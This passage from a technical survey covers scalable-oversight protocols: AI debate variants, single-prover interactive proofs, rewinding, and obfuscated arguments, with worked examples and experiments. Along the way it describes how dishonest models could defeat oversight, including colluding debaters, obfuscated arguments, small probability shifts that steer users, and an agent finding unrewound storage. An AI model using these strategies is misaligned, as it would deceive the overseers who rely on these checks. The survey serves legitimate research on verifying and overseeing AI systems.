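A verifier that reads 20 states does very little work compared with iSMC's, which reads every line of the trace. But the figures for iSMC are measurements, while the figures here are bounds from a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also require a reasoning trace that people could check in full if they had the time. Debate reduces the amount of checking, but people still have to be able to judge each step.

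### Cross-examination

Halving takes little work when the state is as short as a position and a count. For a model that drafts a law, the state might include the whole draft and all the notes that later passages depend on, and the verifier would have to read about 20 versions of that state.

Cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano introduced in 2020, avoids this by letting the debaters and the verifier question separate copies of each model that cannot communicate. This is easy with a language model, since you can ask the same model again with the earlier messages removed from its input. The reset button in the reverse version of iSMC's protocol uses the same idea.

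The proposer now writes out the entire trace, and the critic challenges one step. The verifier reads only that step and the entries it depends on. Its work falls to $O(l \log T)$, where $l$ is the length of one question to a person, and no longer depends on the size of the state.

Using copies of the proposer also makes it harder for the proposer to exploit vague language. Suppose it defends a notice period of "30 days". If the critic says this is too short, the proposer can reply that it means working days. If the critic says it overshoots a deadline, the proposer can reply that it means calendar days. A critic that puts the two objections to separate copies can show the judge the conflicting replies. The proposer can avoid this only by settling on one meaning in advance, which the critic can then attack.

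If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose certificates are exponentially long. For realistic models, the more important gain is that only the critic has to read the whole trace.

### When people disagree

So far, a person's answer to a question has been fixed. In reality, one lawyer may approve a clause that another rejects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by treating each judgement as random, with some probability of a yes. Each step of the debate then works as follows:

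1. The proposer states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 3/4.
2. The two models determine the answer together. Each names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33. This is below 3/4, so the trace records a yes.
3. The critic either accepts the step or stops the debate and disputes the stated probability. If it does, the verifier puts the question to many people and compares their answers with the proposer's figure.

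The second step prevents the proposer from stating an honest probability and then always recording the answer that helps its case. As long as one of the two models picks its number at random, the result is random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. One of the instructions is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Suppose the proposer leaves a study out and says that 3/4 of raters would see such a flaw. If the critic objects, raters look at only that study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

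Tiny errors in the probabilities can add up over a long computation. Suppose a contract passes only if a person approves all 100 of its clauses. The contract always passes if each approval is certain, but only 37% of the time if each has a probability of 99%. The theorem therefore requires that changing every judgement's probability by at most $\delta$ changes the final probability by at most $K\delta$. In the contract example, lowering every approval's probability by one percentage point lowers the final probability by 63 points, so $K$ is at least 63.

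The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$, so the protocol saves effort only if $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,024 for the million complaints. If $K$ doesn't grow with the length of the computation, neither does the number of judgements, but it can still be large. The published protocol draws $192\,(150K)^2 \ln 100$ samples for the disputed step, which is about 20 million human judgements for $K = 1$. These figures serve only to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably manage with far fewer judgements, but the theorem doesn't show that the number would be low enough to be feasible.

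With these figures, the model arguing for the truth wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate raises this probability but requires more judgements.

### How much of a debate someone has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a different quantity, the number of bits the verifier has to read. The paper defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that suffices. If a circuit with $s$ gates can solve the problem, its debate query complexity is at most $\log_2 s + 3$.

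The proof uses cross-examination. The proposer writes down the value of every gate, and the critic either accepts them all or names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with $2^{20}$ gates, the proposer writes 1,048,576 bits, and the critic needs 20 bits to name a gate. The verifier reads those 20 bits and the claimed values of the gate and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. If the gate is an "and" with inputs 1 and 0 and the proposer wrote 1, the verifier can see that the value is wrong. For a circuit about a thousand times larger, with $2^{30}$ gates, the verifier needs to read only 33 bits.

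It is hard for a verifier to read many fewer bits than this. A verifier that reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each one based on the bits before it, can reach fewer than $2^\ell$ different places across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of the $n$ bits of the input, the verifier must be able to reach all of them, so $\ell$ must be more than $\log_2 n$. For a million-bit input, $\ell$ must be at least 20.

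The paper also proves that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It concludes that about 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. That is slightly too optimistic, because the bound depends on the size of the circuit that would judge the original debate. If that circuit has $n^2$ gates for an $n$-bit input, the bound is 43 bits, which is still tiny.

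The number of bits is a poor measure of a person's time, though. Of the 23 bits in the example, 20 are an address that a computer can look up. The other three are easy to check because they belong to a logic gate. If the disputed bit instead records whether a clause is fair, a lawyer may need an hour to check it. The result also assumes all-powerful debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open problems what happens with limited debaters, what happens with questions about human values, and whether debates between real language models scale this way.

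### Does one of the models have to be truthful?

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally capable models with a proper incentive to compete. They worry most about the assumption that one of the models is truthful. Guan and colleagues put the objection more sharply, arguing that debate assumes the verifier has a powerful model on its side, whereas people need scalable oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model.

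The demand for equal abilities is weaker in doubly-efficient debate than this suggests. A critic with enough computing power to do the task once can beat a proposer with unlimited power. However, it must also predict human judgements very accurately, and the task must have a trace that people could check. Without such a trace, a dishonest model may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, a long argument with an error that neither model can feasibly find. (A later section deals with these.)

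Competition between the models, however, is necessary. In the example with the complaints, suppose the critic deliberately disputes the first half, where the count is correct at both the start and the end. The person then ends up reading a complaint that the proposer classified correctly, and the false total passes. No rule of the protocol prevents this. The danger is greatest once the models are in use, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues plan to consult people only during training. After that, users would trust the proposer's answer whenever the critic doesn't object, so two cooperating models could get any answer accepted.

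Defenders reply that training is supposed to produce truthfulness, so nobody has to assume it at the start. The models play a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Even if they have been letting each other's lies pass, a critic wins the debate by pointing to the false step and loses by staying silent, so training rewards it for speaking up. Once critics do this reliably, the proposer does best by telling the truth. With random judgements, a proposer that honestly defends a true claim wins at least 3/5 of the time against any critic, while one that defends a false claim wins at most 2/5 of the time against an honest critic. Neither model has to lie, because the original rules allow both to give the same answer.

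This is a good reply to the charge that debate simply assumes an honest model. But it depends on what training will produce, and the theorems are little help in predicting that. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and said that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise describes its work on debate as combining theory about training equilibria with evidence about the results of training.

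Some equilibria are easier to reach in training than others. The 2025 paper *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol in which every dishonest strategy has a reply that defeats it, but the right reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both models, meaning the best choice whatever the opponent does. They argue that dominant strategies are much easier to train, since a model doesn't have to keep adapting to its opponent. Their guarantee covers only arguments that don't depend too heavily on any single piece of evidence.

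Even a winning honest strategy may be hard to learn. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that have to work out the judge's standards from its verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. They found cases where opposing debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters can learn after only a constant number of mistakes. They also found that a judge's errors can multiply the learner's mistakes. For any number $d$ greater than 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes $d$ mistakes if the judge is always right, but every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d$ times $k$ if the judge is wrong $k$ times. These are worst cases, so they don't show that training real models will fail, but they do show that the defenders' reply needs evidence from training as well as theorems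 about the best strategy.

Even if training succeeds, the models could still have some room to pursue other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examined the protocol for random judgements, which has to tolerate small errors in the stated probabilities. A proposer can shift its probabilities within this tolerance and still win about as often. These shifts can carry information about something the judge never asked about. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In the caffeine review, a model might reach the right conclusion and cite only sound studies, but choose them so that one brand of coffee looks good. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for deviations that persist over many rounds, which makes this kind of influence harder but gives the verifier more work.

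## The case for questioning a single model

Debate protects an overseer only if one of the two models argues for the truth. Two papers from 2026 drop that assumption and have the verifier question a single model, which may be lying. Their protocols work only for some computations, and an earlier theorem explains why.

### Why one prover can't cover every computation

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no efficient protocol with a single prover works for every computation that consults an oracle. ROM stands for random oracle model, in which the oracle's answers follow no pattern. Their hard case is determining whether the oracle gives an odd or even number of yes-answers.

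Suppose a lawyer would approve 600 of a contract's 1,000 clauses, and a dishonest prover claims that the number of approvals is odd. The prover picks one clause at random, pretends the lawyer would give the opposite verdict on it, and otherwise acts as an honest prover would. With that verdict changed, the number would be 599 or 601, so the claim would be true and the honest strategy would convince the verifier.

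The verifier can notice the difference only by asking the lawyer about the altered clause, and if the verdicts follow no pattern, nothing else reveals which clause that is. A verifier that asks about 100 clauses hits it at most 10% of the time on average, so the lie succeeds at least 90% of the time. To reduce that to one in three, the verifier has to ask about at least 667 clauses, which is hardly better than asking about all of them. More rounds of conversation don't help. Assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help either, because cheating this way takes little more work than being honest.

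In a debate, the critic would point to the altered clause. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that any debate with an efficient honest opponent can be converted into a single-prover protocol with the same guarantees. The theorem still holds in the clause example, but the new verifier would have to consult the lawyer about most of the clauses itself. The second model helps by doing this work and reporting honestly on it.

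The lie works because a single answer decides the result and can change while all the others stay the same. Chen and colleagues found protocols for computations that no single answer can decide, and a protocol for oracles whose answers can't change one at a time.

### Computations that survive some wrong answers

A computation is $\varepsilon$-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. Suppose an AI model goes through a million customer complaints to find out whether more than half of them are justified, and a reasonable person would call 400,000 justified. A dishonest model would have to falsify at least 100,001 judgements to change the answer to yes, so the computation is 0.1-robust on these complaints. An exact count of the justified complaints is not robust at all, because changing any one judgement changes the count.

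The formal definition also covers questions that depend on earlier answers. Let $w$ be any list of $\ell$ answers, and run the computation with these answers in place of the oracle's. Write $q_j(w)$ for the $j$-th question in this run and $O$ for the oracle. In the version that Guan and colleagues use, the computation is $\varepsilon$-robust on an input if every list $w$ with

$$\#\{\,j : w_j \neq O(q_j(w))\,\} \le \varepsilon\ell$$

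leads to the same output as the true answers.

The definition counts an answer as wrong only if it is false for the question actually asked. Suppose the first question in a computation is whether an email mentions prices. The next question is whether the email proposes to fix them if the answer is yes, or whether it mentions a competitor if the answer is no. A false answer to the first question changes the second, but a true answer to the new second question is not an error. One falsified answer can therefore change many later questions, and a robust computation must still give the right output.

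Chen and colleagues require robustness on every possible input, while Guan and colleagues require it only on the input at hand. A majority vote over complaints can never meet the stricter requirement, because some possible set of complaints always splits almost evenly.

With the weaker requirement, however, the overseer has to know $\varepsilon$ for the particular input, and finding it can take as much work as the computation itself. For a vote, the overseer can avoid this by requiring a wider margin than the vote needs. If the model judges at least 60% of the complaints unjustified, and less than 10% of all its answers are wrong, then more than half of the complaints are unjustified.

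Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural condition for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every one of their answers being correct means little. They suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or by taking the majority answer from several people. Some debate protocols need a related condition. Prover-estimator debate requires stability, which Li and colleagues equate with fractional block sensitivity, a standard measure of how easily changes to a function's inputs flip its output.

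### Commit, prove, sample

The simplest protocol for robust computations has four steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and writes down every question to the oracle with its answer. It commits to this list by sending the verifier one short hash.
2. The prover shows that it knows a list with this hash, and that a computation given the answers on the list asks exactly the questions on the list and ends with the claimed output. The answers are now ordinary data, so this step needs no oracle, and a general method that Kilian published in 1992 can prove it.
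3. The verifier picks about $2/\varepsilon$ positions at random. The prover reveals the entries there, and the verifier puts each question to the oracle.
4. The verifier accepts if every answer matches.

The hash in step 1 comes from a hash tree. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. To reveal one of a million entries later, it sends the entry and about 20 hashes from the tree, which the verifier uses to recompute the final hash. The prover has to commit before it learns which positions the verifier will pick, because otherwise it could put true answers at only those positions.

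Step 2 catches even a single false step in the logic. A single false judgement would probably get past step 3, but it can't change the output of a robust computation. To change the output, the prover has to falsify more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers, and random sampling easily finds errors that widespread.

If a false output needs 10% of the answers to be wrong ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), 44 samples miss every wrong one with probability at most $0.9^{44}$, just under 1%. With 88 samples the probability is less than one in ten thousand. The length of the list doesn't affect these numbers, so 44 judgements are enough for a thousand complaints or a billion. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more samples. The same 1% takes 459 samples for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 4,603 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

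An honest model could have trouble with step 4. In the theory, the prover gets its answers from the same oracle as the verifier, but a real model would have to predict what people will say. If it predicts each judgement correctly 98% of the time, it gets through 44 checks without a mismatch only 41% of the time, even though its conclusion is correct and errors in 2% of the answers couldn't have changed it. An obvious remedy is to tolerate a few mismatches and take more samples, but the published protocol doesn't do this.

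The protocol's guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes by the people who do the checking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that the theory treats human judgements as the definition of what is correct. In the paper's own protocol, a person carries out the checks, and those who apply it must instead state, for each application, how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly.

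### Provers with unlimited computing power

A prover with enough computing power could find a second list with the same hash and switch to it after seeing the verifier's choices. The protocol therefore has only computational soundness, meaning its guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. The proofs of inference that rely on hash functions have only computational soundness, while the basic version of iSMC's protocol has statistical soundness, which also covers provers with unlimited computing power.

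Chen and colleagues also give two protocols with statistical soundness. These use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and rejects if the list is far from every list that would justify the claim. But the verifier has to get those entries from the prover, which could make them up to suit the questions. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier can confirm each entry by checking the question with the GKR protocol from the section on neural networks and getting the true answer from the oracle.

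If later questions depend on earlier answers, the verifier can't check a question in this way without first knowing the answers it depends on. The protocol then divides the questions into layers, so that each question depends only on answers in earlier layers. At the start, the prover sends a checksum for each layer, long enough that no two lists of answers close to the correct one have the same checksum. The verifier works backwards through the layers with one proof of proximity for each, and every proof must also match the checksums.

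All this saves human judgements but not much computing. Even without layers, the verifier's running time grows with $\varepsilon\ell D$, where $\ell$ is the number of oracle questions and $D$ is the circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path through it. With a million questions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a depth of only 20, $\varepsilon\ell D$ is two million, before constant factors. The verifier can treat a 0.1-robust computation as only 0.001-robust, because that is a weaker condition. This reduces $\varepsilon\ell D$ to 20,000 but raises the number of human judgements from dozens to thousands.

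### One question to a polynomial

The oracles in the parity example can differ in a single answer. Two low-degree oracles can't differ so little, because their answers are the values of low-degree polynomials, and two different polynomials of this kind differ almost everywhere. Barbara and colleagues point out that, for this reason, their method doesn't seem to work against low-degree oracles. For these oracles, Chen and colleagues need only one query, and the computation doesn't have to be robust.

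Suppose, for example, that the oracle squares numbers and the computation queries it on 1 and then on 3. The true answers are 1 and 9, but a dishonest prover wants the second to be 5.

1. The prover puts the questions on a polynomial $G$ and the answers on a polynomial $F$, with the first entry at $t = 0$ and the second at $t = 1$. For the questions, $G(t) = 2t + 1$. The true answers lie on $(2t+1)^2 = 4t^2 + 4t + 1$. The prover instead commits to $F(t) = 4t^2 + 1$, which is 1 at the first position and 5 at the second.
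2. It proves that the computation gives the claimed output if it asks the questions on $G$ and receives the answers on $F$. With the false answer in place, this proof succeeds.
3. The verifier picks a random point, say $t = 4$. The prover has to reveal $G(4) = 9$ and $F(4) = 65$. The verifier asks the oracle about 9, gets 81 and rejects.

In general, the false and true answers agree on at most $Sd$ points, where $S$ is the number of questions and $d$ the oracle's degree. For a million questions, a degree of 100 and a field of $2^{128}$ elements, the chance of picking one of these points is about $3 \times 10^{-31}$. The polynomial commitments rely on a cryptographic assumption, so this protocol has only computational soundness.

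The drawback is that a question about 9 was never part of the computation, and a lawyer can't answer such in-between questions. The method suits databases better, since any database can be extended to a polynomial. But someone trustworthy has to evaluate that polynomial at whatever point the verifier picks, and may have to read the whole database for one answer. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

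### Restoring the model to a saved state

In October 2026 Guan and colleagues proposed another way to keep a prover from adjusting its answers. An overseer who runs an AI model on their own machine can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The restored model has no record of the first question. Guan and colleagues call a protocol that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof.

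Suppose that in a valid list, entry 7 is the sum of entries 2 and 5, and that the prover has no valid list. If it is asked for all three entries in one conversation, it can make up three numbers that fit. If the verifier restores the saved state before each question, the prover has to give entry 7 without knowing which other entries the verifier will compare it with. As long as the saved state includes any random numbers the prover uses, the same question asked from that state always gets the same answer. The prover's answers therefore behave like a list fixed in advance, even if it never wrote one down.

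A hash tree serves the same purpose, but rewinding needs no cryptography, so the protocol also holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues think this matters more now that AI is bringing closer scrutiny to assumptions about which problems are hard. They cite recent AI-discovered results on the exponential time hypothesis and on the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. These results don't break the hash functions the other protocols use, but the rewinding protocol would stay sound even if a later result did.

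The full protocol works like this:

1. The verifier reads the description of the computation once and stores a summary, which it can reuse for every later input.
2. The prover runs the computation and records the oracle's answers and the value of every gate. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, so that any two different records differ in a large share of positions.
3. The verifier reads a few positions, restoring the prover each time, to check that the code is close to that of a valid run with the claimed output.
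4. It picks about $1.8/\varepsilon$ oracle questions at random, recovers each one and its answer from the code with the prover's help, and puts the questions to the oracle.

A false output passes one run with probability at most 1/3. The verifier can repeat the protocol, returning the prover to its initial state each time, until the error probability is as small as required. The honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation.

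The table compares the protocols, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the length of the input, $m$ the length of the output and $d$ the number of layers of questions.

| Protocol | Restriction | Soundness | Oracle questions | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit and sample (Chen and colleagues) | Robust computation | Computational | $1/\varepsilon$ | $n + 1/\varepsilon$ |
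| Proofs of proximity (Chen and colleagues) | Robust computation | Statistical | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d(\varepsilon\ell D + 1/\varepsilon + n)$ |
| Polynomial oracle (Chen and colleagues) | Low-degree oracle | Computational | 1 | $n$ |
| Rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | Robust computation, rewindable prover | Statistical | $1/\varepsilon$ | $n + m + 1/\varepsilon$, after reading the computation once |

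The one-time reading takes time roughly in line with the computation's size. A verifier that checks a general computation only once therefore asks the oracle fewer questions but doesn't save computing time.

In principle, two provers that can't communicate could replace the rewinding. The verifier would ask one all its questions and repeat a random one to the other to check that the answers agree. Unlike rewinding, though, this conversion makes lies harder to catch. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the first prover tailored only one answer, the verifier has only a 1% chance of repeating that question, so it would need about 460 runs to catch the lie with 99% probability.

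### What has to be rewound

Guan and colleagues warn that the protocol is no longer sound if the prover can use storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A chatbot that only reads and writes text is easy to reset, but an AI agent may also have files, a database, a web connection or other agents to talk to, and it could find a record of the verifier's earlier questions in any of these places. The verifier would have to run the agent in a virtual machine, restore the whole machine before each question and block access to everything outside it.

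The reverse version of iSMC's protocol also needs a prover that keeps no memory of earlier questions, but the customer rents the server and has to trust that this is so. Rewinding is realistic for a developer testing a model on company computers, or for an auditor who controls the hardware. A customer who uses the model over the internet can delete earlier messages but can't tell whether the provider keeps a log.

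### Experiments with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Irving and colleagues had used MNIST in a 2018 debate experiment where the judge, a small neural network, received only a few pixels of an image. Guan and colleagues trained a similar judge that identifies the digit correctly from six pixels 59.4% of the time. This judge serves as the oracle, which takes six pixels and a digit and predicts whether the pixels come from an image of that digit. The computation queries the oracle on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and outputs the majority answer.

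They chose 50 images on which a small version of this vote was right and at least 1/8-robust, with a typical robustness of about 0.3. The table gives medians for selected sizes, at an error probability of at most $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion.

| Oracle questions in the computation | Oracle questions by the verifier | Time to run the computation | Verifier's time, as a multiple | Prover's time, as a multiple |
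|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 ($2^8$) | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 ($2^{16}$) | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46.2 | 117 |
| 4,194,304 ($2^{22}$) | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17 | 60.9 |
| 67,108,864 ($2^{26}$) | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12 | 58.8 |

The number of questions to the judge hardly changes as the computation grows by a factor of 262,144. For small computations, the verifier takes far longer than simply running the computation, but it becomes faster once the computation involves about seven million questions.

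The timings make the protocol look worse than it would be in practice, because the judge's answers were computed in advance and each one took a fraction of a nanosecond to look up. If a person needed a minute for each answer, the largest computation would take about 128 years of work and the verifier's 80 questions would take an hour and twenty minutes. (The prover would still have to predict all 67 million answers.)

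A more serious objection is that this task doesn't need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could estimate the majority by sampling about as many sets of pixels as it checks in the protocol. That is true for margins as wide as these, but a prover helps much more when the vote is close. Suppose 49% of the complaints in a large pile are justified and a model claims a majority. A verifier that samples complaints on its own needs about 13,500 judgements to get the answer right with 99% probability. With the commit-and-sample protocol it needs 459, because it only has to find one false entry in a list whose total the prover has already proved.

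The protocol is also useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. The computation in the experiment did neither. The prover was an ordinary program rather than an AI model, and the theory doesn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover's state. With a large model, each restore means copying the model's working memory.

A second experiment measured how much faster the prover runs without cryptography. Guan and colleagues tested Flock, a fast proof system from 2026 for large batches of ordinary computations, on the hash function BLAKE3. They then kept Flock's underlying proof but replaced its hash-based commitments with rewinding. Their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock's, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest batch.

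Part of this gain comes from a lower security setting. Flock's prover can retry offline, so its default setting is meant to require about $2^{128}$ attempts for a successful forgery. A rewound prover gets only one attempt, during its interaction with the verifier, so an error of about $2^{-42}$ is enough. The experiment contained no oracle, and it did not test how well rewinding would work with a language model.

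### The overseer still needs a procedure

Both papers assume that the verifier has an exact description of the computation but lacks the means to carry it out. Guan and colleagues give the example of a language model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. To use any of these protocols, somebody would first have to turn "has the company broken this law?" into a fixed procedure that asks an expert small questions and combines the answers robustly. The model would then have to defend the result of that procedure, even if it reached its own verdict differently. One open problem that Chen and colleagues list is the case where nobody can describe the computation.

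## When one wrong step ruins the result or cannot be found

The single-prover protocols need a computation that tolerates some wrong answers, and debate needs an opponent that can find the wrong one. Whether real reasoning meets either condition depends on how its conclusions rely on their steps, and on whether a model that knows a conclusion is false can find the error in the argument for it.

### Deductions and bodies of evidence

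Suppose an AI model concludes that Anna inherits a house because the will is valid, it leaves the house to the oldest child, and Anna is the oldest child. If any of these three steps is false, the argument fails. A lawyer can check three steps, but some deductions have 1,000, and one false step still makes the argument fail. Random checks would probably miss that step, and the protocols for robust computations guarantee nothing here. Lean's kernel can check the whole deduction if every step has an exact meaning. If the steps need human judgement, the halving debate applies. The lawyer then reads only one step, but the critic must already know the right result of all 1,000.

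An argument from evidence, by contrast, can require many errors to reach a false conclusion. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that counts as justified if most published papers support it. Suppose the model reports that 66 of 99 papers support the claim. If the claim is in fact unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so the model must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A verifier that checks one of the 66 at random finds an error with probability at least 17/66, or about 26%, and the probability that 16 random checks all miss is below 1%. The commit-and-sample protocol's guarantee covers this case.

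How much the verifier has to check depends as much on the margin as on the number of papers. If the model reports that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one mistake among those 50 overturns the result, so the verifier has to check them all.

Li and colleagues measure this fragility by the argument's sensitivity, $\rho$. If the conclusion is false, a verifier that picks a subclaim at random, using the best possible weights, finds a false one with probability at least $1/\rho$. The sensitivity is about 3.9 for the 66 papers, 50 for the 50 papers and 1,000 for the long deduction.

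### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people. An honest and a dishonest debater argued about physics problems in front of judges who reasoned well but knew little physics. (Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.) Barnes and Christiano countered several tricks by changing the rules, such as by adding cross-examination. They had no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long argument that both debaters know contains an error, though neither knows where.

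Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks some number $X$ and makes two claims:

1. No prime factor is smaller than $X$.
2. No prime factor is larger than $X$.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which. If it always knew which, it could narrow down the range to a factor in about a thousand steps. So the debater can't reliably choose the right claim to dispute as long as nobody can factor such numbers.

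This is why halving fails here. With the million complaints, the critic could compare the proposer's midpoint count with its own, but it has nothing to compare the two claims about factors against. If it guesses, it will soon dispute a range that has no factors, and the judge will then side with the dishonest proposer.

Similar arguments are possible without any special mathematics. Suppose a debater wants to defend the false claim that a drug is safe. It finds a question that nobody in the debate can settle, such as whether the patients' liver damage began before the trial. It then claims that the damage did begin before the trial, and that if it did, the drug is safe. In logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Since the drug is not safe, exactly one of the two claims is false, but nobody in the debate can tell which without knowing when the damage began. The debater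 can split each claim the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false, and the honest debater can only reply that each has a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

A judge can't just distrust obfuscated arguments, because some honest arguments look the same. When an honest debater presents a long deduction, a dishonest opponent can claim that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge may check a step and find it correct, but would almost always find the same in an obfuscated argument. In one honest physics argument, the debaters' probabilities for a final claim were never further apart than 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which is hard for people who don't know the subject.

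Barnes and Christiano concede that the RSA example is easy to recognise, since the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. They found no similar way to recognise obfuscated arguments in their physics debates, where they could build one for every question they studied. An experienced physicist may sense that an argument approaches a problem in a suspicious way, but that sense comes from solving hundreds of problems and is hard to justify to a layperson. However, Barnes and Christiano reported no success rates and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws.

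Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the proposer write out an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this isn't always possible, because a computation that is short for an AI system can be far too long to write out in steps that people can judge. The debaters would then have to expand only the part in dispute, which leaves the debate open to obfuscated arguments.

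### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes the rules, which amount to a series of bets:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states a probability for the answer "yes". The prover earns a small reward that grows with the probability the estimator gave to its answer.
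2. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, or declines to bet. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure, the prover wins the difference if it bet in the right direction and loses it otherwise.
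5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with that. At the last level, a person's verdict takes the place of the new estimates.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim 90%, and adds that exactly one subclaim is false, so its figures are consistent. The prover must now find a subclaim whose probability is wrong in a direction it can predict. If it picks one and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. On average it gains nothing, so the estimator has answered the obfuscated argument by reporting its uncertainty honestly.

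A dishonest estimator could try the same move against a true claim. If the claim rests on a deduction with 100 correct steps, the estimator can give the claim a probability of 0 and each step 99%, so the honest prover can win only 0.01 by betting on a step. But if the claim rests on 66 of 99 papers, the estimator has to pretend that at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. Its probabilities for these papers can't average more than 74%, so the prover can bet on a paper whose probability is at least 26 points too low.

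The protocol therefore needs the honest prover's argument to be stable. Write $M$ for the rule that derives the claim from its subclaims, $z$ for the correct answers to the subclaims and $z'$ for possibly wrong ones. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i \quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

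If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho$% chance of being wrong. This $\rho$ equals the sensitivity. The definition of stability used here dates from a July 2026 revision. The first version used conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Three new co-authors found and repaired the error.

The theorem gives two bounds on the prover's average reward. If the prover can break a question down in a $\rho$-stable way over $d$ levels and knows the answer to every subclaim, it can earn at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does. If the prover answers only a share $c$ of questions correctly, some estimator can hold its reward to at most $c/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where $\eta$ is as small as the estimator's computing power allows. Lying therefore lowers the prover's reward. The second bound holds without stability, so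 the prover can't gain on average by using an unstable argument to support a lie. The drawback is that the protocol also rejects true claims when the prover knows only fragile arguments for them.

The estimator's extra computing power is a serious weakness. Its strategy may need on the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2}$$

calls to the prover, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per level and $n$ the length of a claim in bits. Take five levels with three subclaims each, where any two of the three establish the claim above them. The sensitivity is then 1.5. For claims of 1,000 bits and a prover that is right at least 95% of the time, the formula gives about 50 trillion calls, before constant factors. The whole argument has only 243 claims at its lowest level. Bounds like this describe how costs grow for very long arguments, and practical estimators may do much better, but the theorem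 doesn't promise it.

The proof also does not give a practical way to find the estimator's strategy. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator wherever the prover could distinguish its probabilities from the truth. This requires knowing the truth, so training would need another method to find a good strategy.

### A protocol priced by sensitivity

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues is simpler. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The critic then does two things:

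1. It computes the sensitivity of this argument. If the result is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once.
2. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with the weights that came out of the same computation, and the debate moves on to that subclaim.

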